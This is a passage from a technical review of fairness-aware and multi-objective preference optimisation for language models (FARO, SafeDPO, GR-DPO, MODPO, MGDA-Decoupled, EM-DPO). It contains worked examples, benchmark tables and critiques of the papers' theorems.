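| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 (63.91) | 6.81 (63.20) | 12.96 (63.72) | 10.55 (62.86) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 (42.14) | 9.15 (46.55) | 10.86 (44.01) | 9.01 (45.92) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 (58.97) | 9.11 (59.18) | 10.87 (57.66) | 8.04 (58.91) |

Every constraint lowered every bias score, and demographic parity more than halved Gemma's. But Gemma's accuracy barely changed, so it still named someone in more than a third of the cases where it should have declined. Because BBQ's score for ambiguous questions works like Diff-Bias, the lower score means that Gemma's errors became more balanced: stereotyped errors fell from about 25% of answers to 22%, while counter-stereotyped errors rose from 11% to 15%.

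The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the baseline is the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint. Ordinary reward training might account for some or all of the improvement. Gemma's baseline scores also come from results already reported elsewhere. It is unclear, too, why equal agreement with different groups of annotators would make answers less stereotyped, since the constraint doesn't refer to what an answer says.

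The team also used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many different identities. They drew ten answers to each prompt, had the reward model pick one, and divided its toxicity by that of an answer sampled directly. A ratio below 1 means that reranking reduced toxicity:

| | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
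| Phi-3 Mini | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Only Gemma improved a lot. Equalised odds had the smallest effect on Gemma's BBQ score but the largest effect here, so neither result predicts the other. Choi and colleagues don't explain how they reranked answers for the original models, which makes that column hard to interpret.

A smaller test on US census data does include an unconstrained baseline, but the task was to predict employment and involved no language model. A demographic parity constraint cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, while a method that adjusts a finished classifier left a gap of 0.026. The baseline gap was uncertain (±0.026). Accuracy rose slightly under the constraint, from 87.7% to 88.9%. Each constraint achieved the smallest gap on its own measure, but demographic parity left the equalised-odds gap almost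 unchanged (0.111, against 0.112 without a constraint), so developers who choose one definition of fairness can't count on meeting the others.

The DPO version appears only as a formula in the appendix. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites FARO without testing it, but one of its baselines is broadly similar, adding a penalty to a personalised reward model to reduce differences between users. The penalty made little difference for minority users, for whom accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.3% on one dataset and fell from 69.7% to 69.1% on the other.

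*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) adds a fairness term to DPO's implicit rewards, but the term spreads reward gaps more evenly across individual preference pairs rather than across demographic groups.

### A fair reward can produce a less fair policy

Choi and colleagues claim to prove that fairness carries over from the reward model to the policy, but their theorem fails in a small example. According to the theorem, a policy trained on a FARO reward has at most the group disparity of one trained on an ordinary reward, plus a small error. If the theorem were true, developers could check the reward model for fairness and trust the policy trained on it.

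Suppose two equally large groups each have a prompt with two possible answers, a detailed explanation and a brief one, and β is 1. The table shows how likely the detailed explanation is:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model writes it | 90% | 50% |
| Annotators prefer it | 50% | 90% |
| Policy trained on the ordinary reward writes it | 90% | 90% |
| Policy trained on the parity-constrained reward writes it | 90% | 50% |

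Group 1's annotators are evenly split, so the ordinary reward is the same for both answers and the policy's probability of giving the detailed explanation stays at 90%. Group 2's annotators favour the detailed explanation nine to one, which gives it a reward advantage of log 9, or about 2.2. That multiplies its odds by nine and raises its probability from 50% to 90%, so both groups now get detailed explanations equally often.

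Under the constraint, the model's average agreement with group 1 is 0.5 whatever the reward is, because that group's choices are evenly split. Exact parity therefore requires 0.5 for group 2 as well, which is only possible if its reward advantage is zero. The constrained reward then leaves the policy unchanged from the reference model, with the same 40-point disparity.

The proof starts from the fact that, for a single prompt, a larger reward gap makes the better-scoring answer more likely. Its next step is that smaller disparities in reward must produce smaller disparities in the policy. This doesn't follow when the reference model already treats the groups differently, because an uneven reward can offset that difference. The theorem would have held here if the reference model had written detailed explanations half the time for both groups. The earlier draft stated the result "under standard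 monotonicity assumptions", but the 2026 version leaves out this condition.

The theorem still fails if disparity is measured by agreement. Suppose the reference model favours an answer 83% of the time for one group and 36% for the other, while annotators choose it 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. With an ordinary reward, the policy's answers match the two groups' choices almost equally often, but with a parity-constrained reward, the match rates differ by about 16 percentage points.

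The claim holds if disparity means a gap in the average of $\sigma(u)$, which FARO-DPO constrains. An ideal policy's implicit reward gaps equal the reward gaps it was trained on, so the policy inherits whatever parity the reward had. But $u$ measures only how the policy differs from the reference model, and users also see what the policy kept from that model.

Choi and colleagues also bound how much training can worsen fairness. The policy's disparity is at most the reference model's plus $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the two. Since a disparity between probabilities can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.5. In the 80/20 example, DPO moved answer 1 from 50% to 97%, a divergence of 0.56, which exceeds that threshold even with only two answers to choose from.

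### SafeDPO can build its limit into the pairs

A limit on each answer is easier to add to DPO than a limit on group averages. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the policy never write an unsafe answer, using a dataset that labels every answer as safe or unsafe. Earlier methods, such as the one in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024), limit the average amount of harm, which allows some unsafe answers.

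Kim and colleagues begin by setting the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity. The exact solution that DPO starts from then gives these answers a probability of zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, a safe answer now beats an unsafe one every time, so developers can enforce the limit by editing the pairs:

- If the chosen answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
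- If both answers are unsafe, discard the pair.

After that, Kim and colleagues train with the ordinary DPO loss, without penalty weights or a model that predicts harm. They also add an optional margin, which strengthens the training signal from pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *BSO* (2026) describes this margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. The margin doesn't change the ideal policy, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is already infinite. Safety was high even without it, and a very large margin made answers less helpful.

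An automatic judge rated 95.5% to 97.9% of SafeDPO's answers as harmless, across models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. On the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, all of SafeDPO's answers were harmless. When pairs with an unsafe chosen answer were deleted and none were swapped, only 26.5% of answers were harmless.

The strict limit also made the model more cautious. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which include a question about killing someone in a video game. SafeRLHF, which limits average harm, refused 3.2% of them, but only 84.5% of its answers to the unsafe prompts were harmless.

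Developers could apply the same rule to content bias by labelling stereotyped answers as unsafe. The swapped pairs would then work like the debiasing pairs that other researchers wrote by hand. The rule would help only with answers that are unacceptable on their own.

Group parity is a property of many answers together. A reference letter that praises Maria's warmth and one that praises David's leadership may both be good, but it is a problem if a model consistently praises women for warmth and men for leadership. A safety label on a single letter cannot capture this pattern, because whether the next letter for Maria should mention leadership depends on what the model writes for everyone else, which changes during training.

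This dependence also makes parity harder to train. The ordinary DPO loss is an average over pairs, so a single pair gives an unbiased estimate of it, but estimating a gap between two groups requires at least one pair from each. Choi and colleagues processed one pair at a time and combined the updates from 16 pairs. If a group supplied 5% of the data, 44% of these sets of 16 would contain none of its pairs.

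Even a set with eight pairs from each of two groups would give too noisy an estimate of the gap. If $p$ varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.25, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10, twice the tolerance in the worked example, when the true gap is zero. Developers using FARO-DPO would have to estimate the gap from many more pairs before each change to the penalty weights, and repeat the estimate as the policy changes.

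## What does protecting one group cost the others?

When groups share one policy, protecting the worst-off group usually makes another group worse off. How much worse depends on what developers set out to maximise. Suppose they can choose between three policies, p, q and r, that serve two equally large groups. The table shows each group's utility, meaning how much its members value the answers they get:

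| | Group A | Group B | Average | Lower of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| q | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| r | 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 3.5 | 2 |

A group's regret is the gap between its utility and the most it could get from any of the three policies. Under q, for example, B has no regret, but A gets 4 less than it would under p.

Developers who want the highest average choose p, those who want the best result for the worst-off group choose q, and those who want to minimise the largest regret choose r. Under q, group A loses 4 and group B gains 3 compared with p. Under r, A loses 2 and B gains 1.5.

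Unlike the average, the worst-group objective doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. If A made up 99% of users, p would average 9.92 and q 5.99, but the worst-group objective would still select q.

### Comparisons do not fix a zero point

Adding 5 to all of B's utilities doesn't change its members' choices, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in utility. But the lower of the two groups' utilities becomes 7 under p, 6 under q and 8 under r, so the worst-group pick moves from q to r. Adding 10 instead would move it to p. The average-utility pick is still p, and the regret pick is still r because the constant cancels when B's utility is subtracted from B's best.

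The theorem with which Shirali and colleagues defend the average starts from this problem. Let a rule $f$ combine the groups' rewards for an answer, written as a list $\mathbf{r}$, into one score. The data leave an unknown constant in each group's rewards, so the rule should rank answers the same way whatever constants one adds. They argue that this requires

$$f(\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}) = f(\mathbf{r}) + \psi(\mathbf{v})$$

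for every change $\mathbf{v}$ in the rewards, where $\psi$ is some function. A given change in rewards then changes the score by the same amount wherever it starts, and two changes in a row have the sum of their separate effects. The only continuous functions that behave like this are weighted sums, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The theorem rules out applying the worst-group objective to rewards. It also rules out Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities. (The proof slightly overstates the result, since the exponential of a weighted sum would pass the test too, but it would rank answers in the same order as the sum.)

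The theorem doesn't apply to regret, because it covers only rules that score an answer from its own rewards. The policy that regret selects also depends on which other policies are available. For example, none of the three goals would select a fourth policy that gives A nothing and B 9, but adding it raises B's regret under r to 5.5 and changes the regret choice to q. Shirali and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to Borda count for the same reason, and they attribute Borda count's sensitivity to sampling to this dependence on other answers.

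Comparisons do not fix a unit of utility either. If B's utilities were three times as large and its members' choice sharpness a third as high, they would again make the same choices. The table shows which policy each goal selects under either change:

| | As given | B plus 5 | B times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | p | p | q |
| Best for the worse-off group | q | r | r |
| Smallest largest regret | r | r | q |
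| Highest Nash welfare | q | p | q |

No goal holds under both changes. The average is well defined only if choice sharpness is the same for everyone, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explicitly assume for their results in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) summarises the classic finding that the admissible welfare function depends on how far different people's utilities can be compared.

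### The case for the worst-off

*The Sign Estimator* defends the average by arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms. Egalitarians object that an average lets gains to people who are doing well offset losses to people who are doing badly, who get nothing in return. Under p, A gets 4 more than under q, and none of that goes to B. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their future place in society would protect the worst position. He applied this to goods such as income, which are easier to compare between people than satisfaction with an answer.

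A weighted average can answer part of the objection. If B gets more than 57% of the weight, q has the highest score. But developers have to decide in advance which group should get extra weight, whereas training with the worst-group objective identifies that group automatically. No set of weights gives r alone the highest score, because r lies exactly halfway between p and q. At the one weighting where r ties with p, q ties with them too.

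*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes another egalitarian option, which subtracts a multiple of the variance in utility from the average utility. With a multiple of 0.04, it selects r. With a multiple of 0.5, it would rank p below a policy that gave both groups a utility of 1, even though both groups would be better off under p.

Shirali and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish which goal is right, because a rule that gives A all the weight and B none also passes their test. They prefer equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification, but they concede that the choice of aggregation is a social and policy question. They add that in some cases it may be doubtful that people have a reward function at all, and developers would then have to define the goal through choice probabilities.

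GR-DPO avoids the zero-point problem because it compares losses, which depend only on choices. Adding 5 to all of B's utilities leaves B's loss unchanged. But a loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, so GR-DPO gives developers a well-defined goal but doesn't measure how well off anyone is.

### A parameter between the average and the worst case

The mixed objective that Ramesh and colleagues offer alongside GR-DPO has a trade-off parameter, $\chi$, which runs from 0 to 1:

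$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_g \;+\; \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is group $g$'s DPO loss and $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight that developers choose. Setting $\chi = 1$ gives GR-DPO, and $\chi = 0$ gives ordinary DPO if the fixed weights match the groups' shares of the data. For values of $\chi$ between 0 and 1, each group's weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is an adaptive weight like GR-DPO's. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi$ at 0.5, neither group's weight can fall below 25%.

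The parameter can behave abruptly. Take the 80/20 example again, with a shared policy that doesn't see group labels, fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and β at 0.1. This is how often the best policy gives answer 1, which the majority mildly prefers:

| χ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 97% | 91% | 75% | 50% |

A developer who tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would see no difference between them. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work. The trade-off is also conceptually difficult. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) points out that trading fairness against efficiency assumes that one can compare utilities between people, but lowering the loss by 0.1 may matter much more to one group than to another.

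### Groups give up less when they need not share an answer

A policy that served A as well as p does and B as well as q does would give them utilities of 10 and 5. It would have a higher average and lower regret than p, q or r, and would leave the worse-off group as well off as q does. Brodkey and colleagues give a guarantee for policies that take a user's group memberships as input, even when the groups overlap. Their method, GLHF, adapts Nash learning so that no single mix of answers has much advantage over the policy within any group. They measure each group's distortion against the best mix for that group. With enough data, the bound for every group approaches the one Gölz and colleagues proved for Nash learning on a whole population.

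In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst distortion for any group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. GLHF chooses from a fixed list of answers to one prompt, so its guarantee doesn't cover training a whole language model. It also needs each user's group as an input when it answers them, and it needs more comparisons as the smallest group's share shrinks.

### MODPO puts weights on rewards

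Developers face similar trade-offs between goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They can collect separate choices for each goal, give each goal a fixed weight and minimise the weighted sum of the DPO losses. This loses information about strength of preference, just as pooling people's choices does. Suppose one answer is more helpful by a reward gap of 1 but less harmless by a gap of 6, and helpfulness has 80% of the weight. The numbers match those in the 80/20 example for groups, so minimising the weighted loss ranks this answer higher by 0.345, although the weighted rewards rank it lower by 0.4.

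MODPO, an early method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced, weights the rewards themselves. With two goals, developers first fit a reward model for one of them, say harmlessness. They then train the language model on the choices about helpfulness with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-(1-w)\,\Delta}{w}\right)$$

where $w$ is the weight of helpfulness, $u$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, and $\Delta$ is the same difference in harmlessness according to the reward model. If the true gap in helpfulness is $d$, the loss is lowest at $u = wd + (1-w)\Delta$, the weighted sum of the two gaps. In the example this is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so training makes the helpful but harmful answer less likely.

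In theory, MODPO has the same best policy as RLHF with a weighted sum of reward models. Zhou and colleagues trained models with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, using 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset with separate choices about each. With simulated choices, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of RLHF and better than those of weighted DPO losses. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. The evaluation relied on automatic judges. MODPO also still needs a reward model for every goal except one.

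### MGDA-Decoupled looks for an update that helps every goal

Even well-chosen weights can produce an update that improves one goal but worsens another. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) argue that fixed weights tend to favour goals that are easier to learn. Their method sets new weights at every training step and uses only DPO losses, with no reward model.

It works with gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for the helpfulness loss and (−1, 1) for the harmlessness loss. A step against their average, (1.5, 1), lowers the helpfulness loss but raises the harmlessness loss. Weighting the gradients by 0.2 and 0.8 gives (0, 1), and a step against that lowers both losses at the same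 rate. The older multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses these weights by finding the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients.

MGDA tends to give too much weight to goals with small gradients, including goals that the model has nearly mastered. MGDA-Decoupled therefore divides each gradient by its goal's loss before choosing the weights, which favours goals that still have a high loss. It then applies those weights to the original gradients, which weakens the guarantee that every goal improves. For example, if the divided gradients were (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness, the update would raise the harmlessness loss whenever that loss was less than 0.375 times the helpfulness loss. This is unlikely to matter early in training, because all DPO losses start at 0.69.

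Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, which rates answers on instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The table shows net win rates (wins minus losses, in percentage points), overall and on whichever of the four goals had the lowest rate:

| | Gemma 2 2B, overall | Gemma 2 2B, weakest goal | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, overall | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, weakest goal |
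|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 13.8 | 4.7 | −64.1 | −61.4 |
| DPO on summed ratings | 14.6 | 4.7 | −62.3 | −58.8 |
| Equal fixed weights | 14.8 | 5.2 | −60.1 | −57.4 |
| Group DRO | 15.3 | 5.3 | −60.9 | −57.7 |
| MGDA, gradients of equal length | 14.4 | 4.7 | −60.1 | −56.8 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | 5.6 | −59.4 | −57.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled had the best overall result on both models, but on the weakest goal it beat equal weights by less than half a point. The significance tests compared each method only with the model before DPO. Group DRO did better than MGDA-Decoupled on honesty with Gemma, and the equal-length version of MGDA did better on three of the four goals with Qwen, although according to the abstract MGDA-Decoupled had the highest win rates on each goal. The test was also mild, because honesty and truthfulness overlap and harmlessness was not among the goals.

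*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested goals that conflict more sharply. In its summarisation data, the better summary was the longer one in 60% of examples, so quality and brevity often conflicted. Developers using the paper's method, RACO, first set a weight for each goal. RACO then adjusts each training update towards one that helps every goal, but caps each goal's share of the adjustment at its weight. When the weights were unequal, training with plain weighted losses generally improved the goal with the larger weight and made the other worse, while RACO improved both.

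They also tested helpfulness against harmlessness on four models. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, a judge that put harmlessness first preferred RACO's answers to those of both rival methods on every model, in 53% to 77% of comparisons. With equal weights, RACO won slightly less than half of the comparisons in three of the eight match-ups.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces weights with thresholds, maximising one goal while keeping each of the others above a set level. In the opening example, maximising A's utility while keeping B's at 3 or above would select r, the compromise that no set of weights makes the unique best choice.

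### Balance between goals is not balance between people

Groups can disagree about what a goal means as well as how much it matters. Readers in a hurry and readers who want detail, for example, would call different summaries helpful. Zhou and colleagues treat groups as different weightings of the same goals. If groups differed only in those weightings, a model that improved on every goal would be better for everyone, though not equally. But a dataset of choices about helpfulness combines both groups' preferences, as ordinary DPO does, and balancing helpfulness against harmlessness doesn't help whichever readers were outvoted. UltraFeedback can't show such a disagreement, because GPT-4 supplied its ratings.

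Developers could give MODPO or MGDA-Decoupled one dataset per group instead of one per goal. MODPO would then maximise a weighted average of the groups' rewards, the kind of objective that Shirali and colleagues' theorem allows. MGDA-Decoupled would have trouble when groups directly disagree. In the 80/20 example, with a shared policy, the groups' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so their shortest weighted average is zero and the policy stays at the reference model, as it does under the worst-group objective. Neither team tested its method on groups of people.

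## What if nobody recorded which group each annotator belongs to?

Most preference datasets don't show who made each choice, so developers can't weight, constrain or compare groups, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

Two very different populations can produce identical data. In the 80/20 example, annotators pick answer 1 in 58.5% of comparisons, although answer 2's average reward is 0.4 higher. They would pick answer 1 just as often if everybody preferred it by a reward gap of 0.345. Even with a million anonymous choices, a developer would get the same percentage from both populations.

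Missing group labels matter only when groups disagree. In most of the Pew survey questions that Shirali and colleagues examined, Borda count and average reward ranked the options in the same order, possibly because the political groups often gave similar answers. Anonymous data can also contain clues to a disagreement. With three or more answers, there may be no single set of rewards that fits the pooled choices. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, this would show that people differ. An and Du describe distributional preference learning, a method by Siththaranjan and colleagues that gives each answer a spread of scores instead of a single score and can flag comparisons in which a hidden factor seems to matter. But a good fit doesn't show that people agree, since with only two answers there is always a single reward gap that fits the pooled choices.

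### Anonymous choices do not reveal the average reward

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons to rank answers by average reward if there are at least two answers and two types of people. The limit comes from the data, so it applies to RLHF as much as to DPO. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for people who always pick the answer they value more, and Procaccia and colleagues had extended it to the Bradley–Terry model. The new version covers any continuous model of choice.

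One of the proofs works by diluting a population with people who are indifferent between the two answers. If we multiply everyone's rewards in the 80/20 population by 10 and add nine indifferent people for every original member, the average reward still favours answer 2 by 0.4, because the rewards are ten times as large but only a tenth of the people have them. The share of choices for answer 1, however, falls from 58.5% to 53%. With a factor of 100 instead of 10, it falls to 50.3%.

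The same dilution brings a population whose average favours answer 1 just as close to 50%. For any fixed number of labels, a large enough dilution factor makes the two datasets almost impossible to tell apart, so no method can do better than chance on both. *Learnable* here means that some number of labels is enough to do better than chance, where that number can depend on the average rewards but not on how opinions are spread. *The Sign Estimator* is consistent with the theorem only because of its symmetry assumption, which the 80/20 population violates.

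Another way around the theorem is to record how long each choice took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, with this added data, anonymous choices reveal the population's average preference. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. In the 80/20 example, the people who strongly prefer answer 2 would usually decide sooner than the rest. Standard datasets don't include response times yet, although they would be easy to log. Developers would also have to separate deciding time from reading time, which is longer for long answers.

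### Two labels from the same person allow a correction

Developers can improve on DPO if they know which choices came from the same person, even if they know nothing else about that person. Shirali and colleagues start from the reason DPO fails. DPO treats the share of people who pick an answer as if it came from one person with the average reward gap. Because the logistic curve bends, averaging the choice probabilities of different people gives a different result. Their correction adds a term for the bend:

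$$P(y_w \succ y_l) \approx \sigma(u) + \frac{c}{2}\,\sigma''(u)\,V$$

As before, $u$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. $V$ is the variance of the reward gap across people, so it is zero if everyone agrees. The second derivative $\sigma''(u)$, which measures how the curve bends, has the opposite sign to $u$, so the correction pulls the prediction towards the less favoured answer. The strength of the correction is $c$. The theory gives $c = 1$, and $c = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the whole expression. The expression can fall below zero when $V$ is large, so it is given a small positive floor.

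The formula works well on the 80/20 example if $V$ is known. The average gap, measured as answer 1 minus answer 2, is −0.4, and the variance is 7.84. Without the correction, the formula predicts that people pick answer 1 in 40.1% of comparisons. The correction adds 18.6 percentage points, giving 58.7%, close to the true 58.5%. A policy that favoured answer 2 by the right amount would therefore fit the data, even though most choices went to answer 1.

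Estimating $V$ is harder. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that works by minimising an average loss over anonymous choices can do it reliably. With pairs of choices by the same person, they train a separate model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. They then apply it to the same comparison twice:

$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(u)^2}$$

$J_1$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person would pick $y_w$ both times, and $J_2$ is the probability that they would pick $y_w$ and then $y_l$. Their sum is the overall probability of picking $y_w$. The numerator is therefore the variance between people in how likely they are to pick $y_w$. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts this into a variance in rewards.

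The conversion is only accurate when people's gaps are close to the average. In the 80/20 example it gives a variance of about 1.5 instead of 7.84, because the minority picks answer 2 almost every time whether its gap is 6 or 60. With $c = 1$, training from the reference model would then give a gap of 0.55 in favour of answer 1, which is worse than DPO's 0.345. With $c = 5$, the gap would be 0.44 in favour of answer 2, close to the correct 0.4, but developers would need to know the correct result before they could choose that value of $c$.

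The correction did better in Shirali and colleagues' simulated world with 40 responses, where prompts and responses are positions on a circle. One type of user wants the response 10 places behind the prompt, another wants the one at the same place, and the third wants the one 10 places ahead. DPO favoured the middle position. With $c = 1$, the corrected version favoured the two outer positions, as the best policy does, and larger values of $c$ brought it closer to that policy. The three types were equally common, so the test didn't include a small group with intense preferences.

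### A label from every group allows an exact loss

If developers go much further and get one label from each group on every pair, they can use a loss from Shirali and colleagues that leads to the policy with the highest average reward, given enough data. This loss uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree.

Unanimous choices are useful because of how the odds multiply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group's odds of picking answer 1 over answer 2 are $e$ to the power of its reward gap. The odds that a unanimous verdict is for answer 1 are the product of the groups' odds, which is $e$ to the power of the sum of the gaps. With $K$ equally large groups, the sum is $K$ times the average gap, so the loss is

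$$-\log\sigma(K u) \quad \text{if all groups agree, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With one group this is the DPO loss. (The last line of the proof drops the factor $K$, but the loss needs it.)

The 80/20 population can be treated as five equal groups, four with a gap of 1 in favour of answer 1 and one with a gap of 6 in favour of answer 2. Together, the gaps favour answer 2 by 2, so 88% of unanimous verdicts are for answer 2, and training on these verdicts gives the correct average gap of 0.4. But all five groups agree in only 0.6% of comparisons, so developers would need about 840 labels for each pair they could use.

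Throwing away the other 99.4% looks wasteful, but Shirali and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable. With more than three groups, any loss of this kind that leads to the best policy has to ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. The reason is already visible with two groups, C and D. The table shows three populations in which the average reward gap is zero, so the best policy is always the reference model:

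| | C picks 1, D picks 2 | C picks 2, D picks 1 | Both pick 1 | Both pick 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are indifferent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| C favours 1 by 3, D favours 2 by 3 | 90.7% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| C favours 2 by 3, D favours 1 by 3 | 0.2% | 90.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

For training to stay at the reference model, the pushes from the four outcomes have to cancel out in every row. If the loss moved the policy towards answer 1 whenever C picked 1 and D picked 2, that push would come from a quarter of the data in the first population, nearly all of it in the second and almost none in the third. The pushes can cancel out in all three only if neither kind of disagreement between C and D moves the policy. A disagreement shows which group prefers which answer, but the average also depends on how strongly each group prefers it, which a single vote from each group doesn't show.

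The theorem assumes that the groups are equally large and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the loss is a sum over separate pairs and depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. The two-label correction doesn't contradict the theorem because it only approximates the best policy. Developers can also fit a reward model for each group, relabel the pairs by average reward and run DPO on the result. This uses all the data and still needs no reinforcement learning, but it requires training the extra reward models.

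In the simulated world, where the three types agreed more often, the unanimous-pairs loss brought the policy close to the best one. The remaining differences probably came from limited data and imperfect training.

### EM-DPO finds hidden types from people's choices

Even developers who can ask annotators about themselves may not know what to ask. For example, the readers who want short summaries may be the ones in a hurry, and most questionnaires don't ask about that. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) propose a method that sorts annotators into groups by their choices instead. It normally needs an identifier that links each person's choices, but it doesn't need to know the person's group.

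EM-DPO uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. The missing part here is each annotator's type. Developers choose the number of types, make one copy of the reference model for each, and assume at first that all types are equally common. The copies also need different starting assignments, which come from a simple clustering of the annotators. The method then repeats three steps:

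1. For each annotator $i$ and type $k$, calculate the probability $m_{ik}$ that the annotator belongs to the type. It is proportional to the type's estimated share of the population, multiplied by the probability that policy $k$ assigns to each of the annotator's choices.
2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
3. Train policy $k$ with DPO on everybody's choices, weighting each annotator's pairs by $m_{ik}$.

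Suppose two policies have already learned the preferences of the two groups in the 80/20 example. An annotator who picks answer 2 once has a 48% chance of belonging to the minority. If they make the equivalent choice on three similar pairs, the chance rises to 93%. Linking each person's choices therefore makes their group much easier to infer, even if nobody records their name or group.

The result is one policy per type, which is enough if developers can work out each user's type. If they need a single policy, Chidambaram and colleagues choose the one that minimises the largest regret. A type's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own policy:

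$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k], \qquad r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The implicit reward of each type's policy replaces a reward model. In the practical version, developers train a new policy on all the pairs and measure each type's regret. They then give more weight to annotators who probably belong to the types with high regret, and repeat the process. This resembles GR-DPO, except that a type doesn't gain weight merely because its choices are hard to predict.

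Minimising the largest regret also leads to a different policy in the 80/20 example. The majority loses 1 whenever the policy gives answer 2, and the minority loses 6 whenever it gives answer 1. The largest regret is smallest when the policy gives answer 2 about 86% of the time, whereas the worst-group objective left both answers at 50%. Like any comparison of rewards between groups, this assumes that both groups have the same choice sharpness.

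### Hidden types made little difference to accuracy

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO with Mistral 7B on GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of survey questions that Ramesh and colleagues also used. They simulated 1,500 annotators from four countries, each answering 32 questions according to the distribution of opinions in their country. The table shows how often the model ranked a country's held-out pairs correctly, in per cent, with each country's share of the annotators in brackets:

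| | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| EM-DPO, best policy for the country | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| DPO with the true country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

The smallest group gained 2.9 points, but Indonesia lost 1.7. Even the true labels made little difference, so there was little improvement for EM-DPO to recover. The comparison also slightly favours EM-DPO, because the team used the evaluation data to pick the best of EM-DPO's four policies for each country. EM-DPO produced larger implicit reward gaps than ordinary DPO in every country, but a larger gap means only that a policy is more confident.

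The single policy's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset, about personality, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. These regrets are calculated from the implicit rewards of the policies EM-DPO trained, for the types it found, so they don't independently measure how well the model serves real groups. On the personality data, the team used four types although the simulated population had only three.

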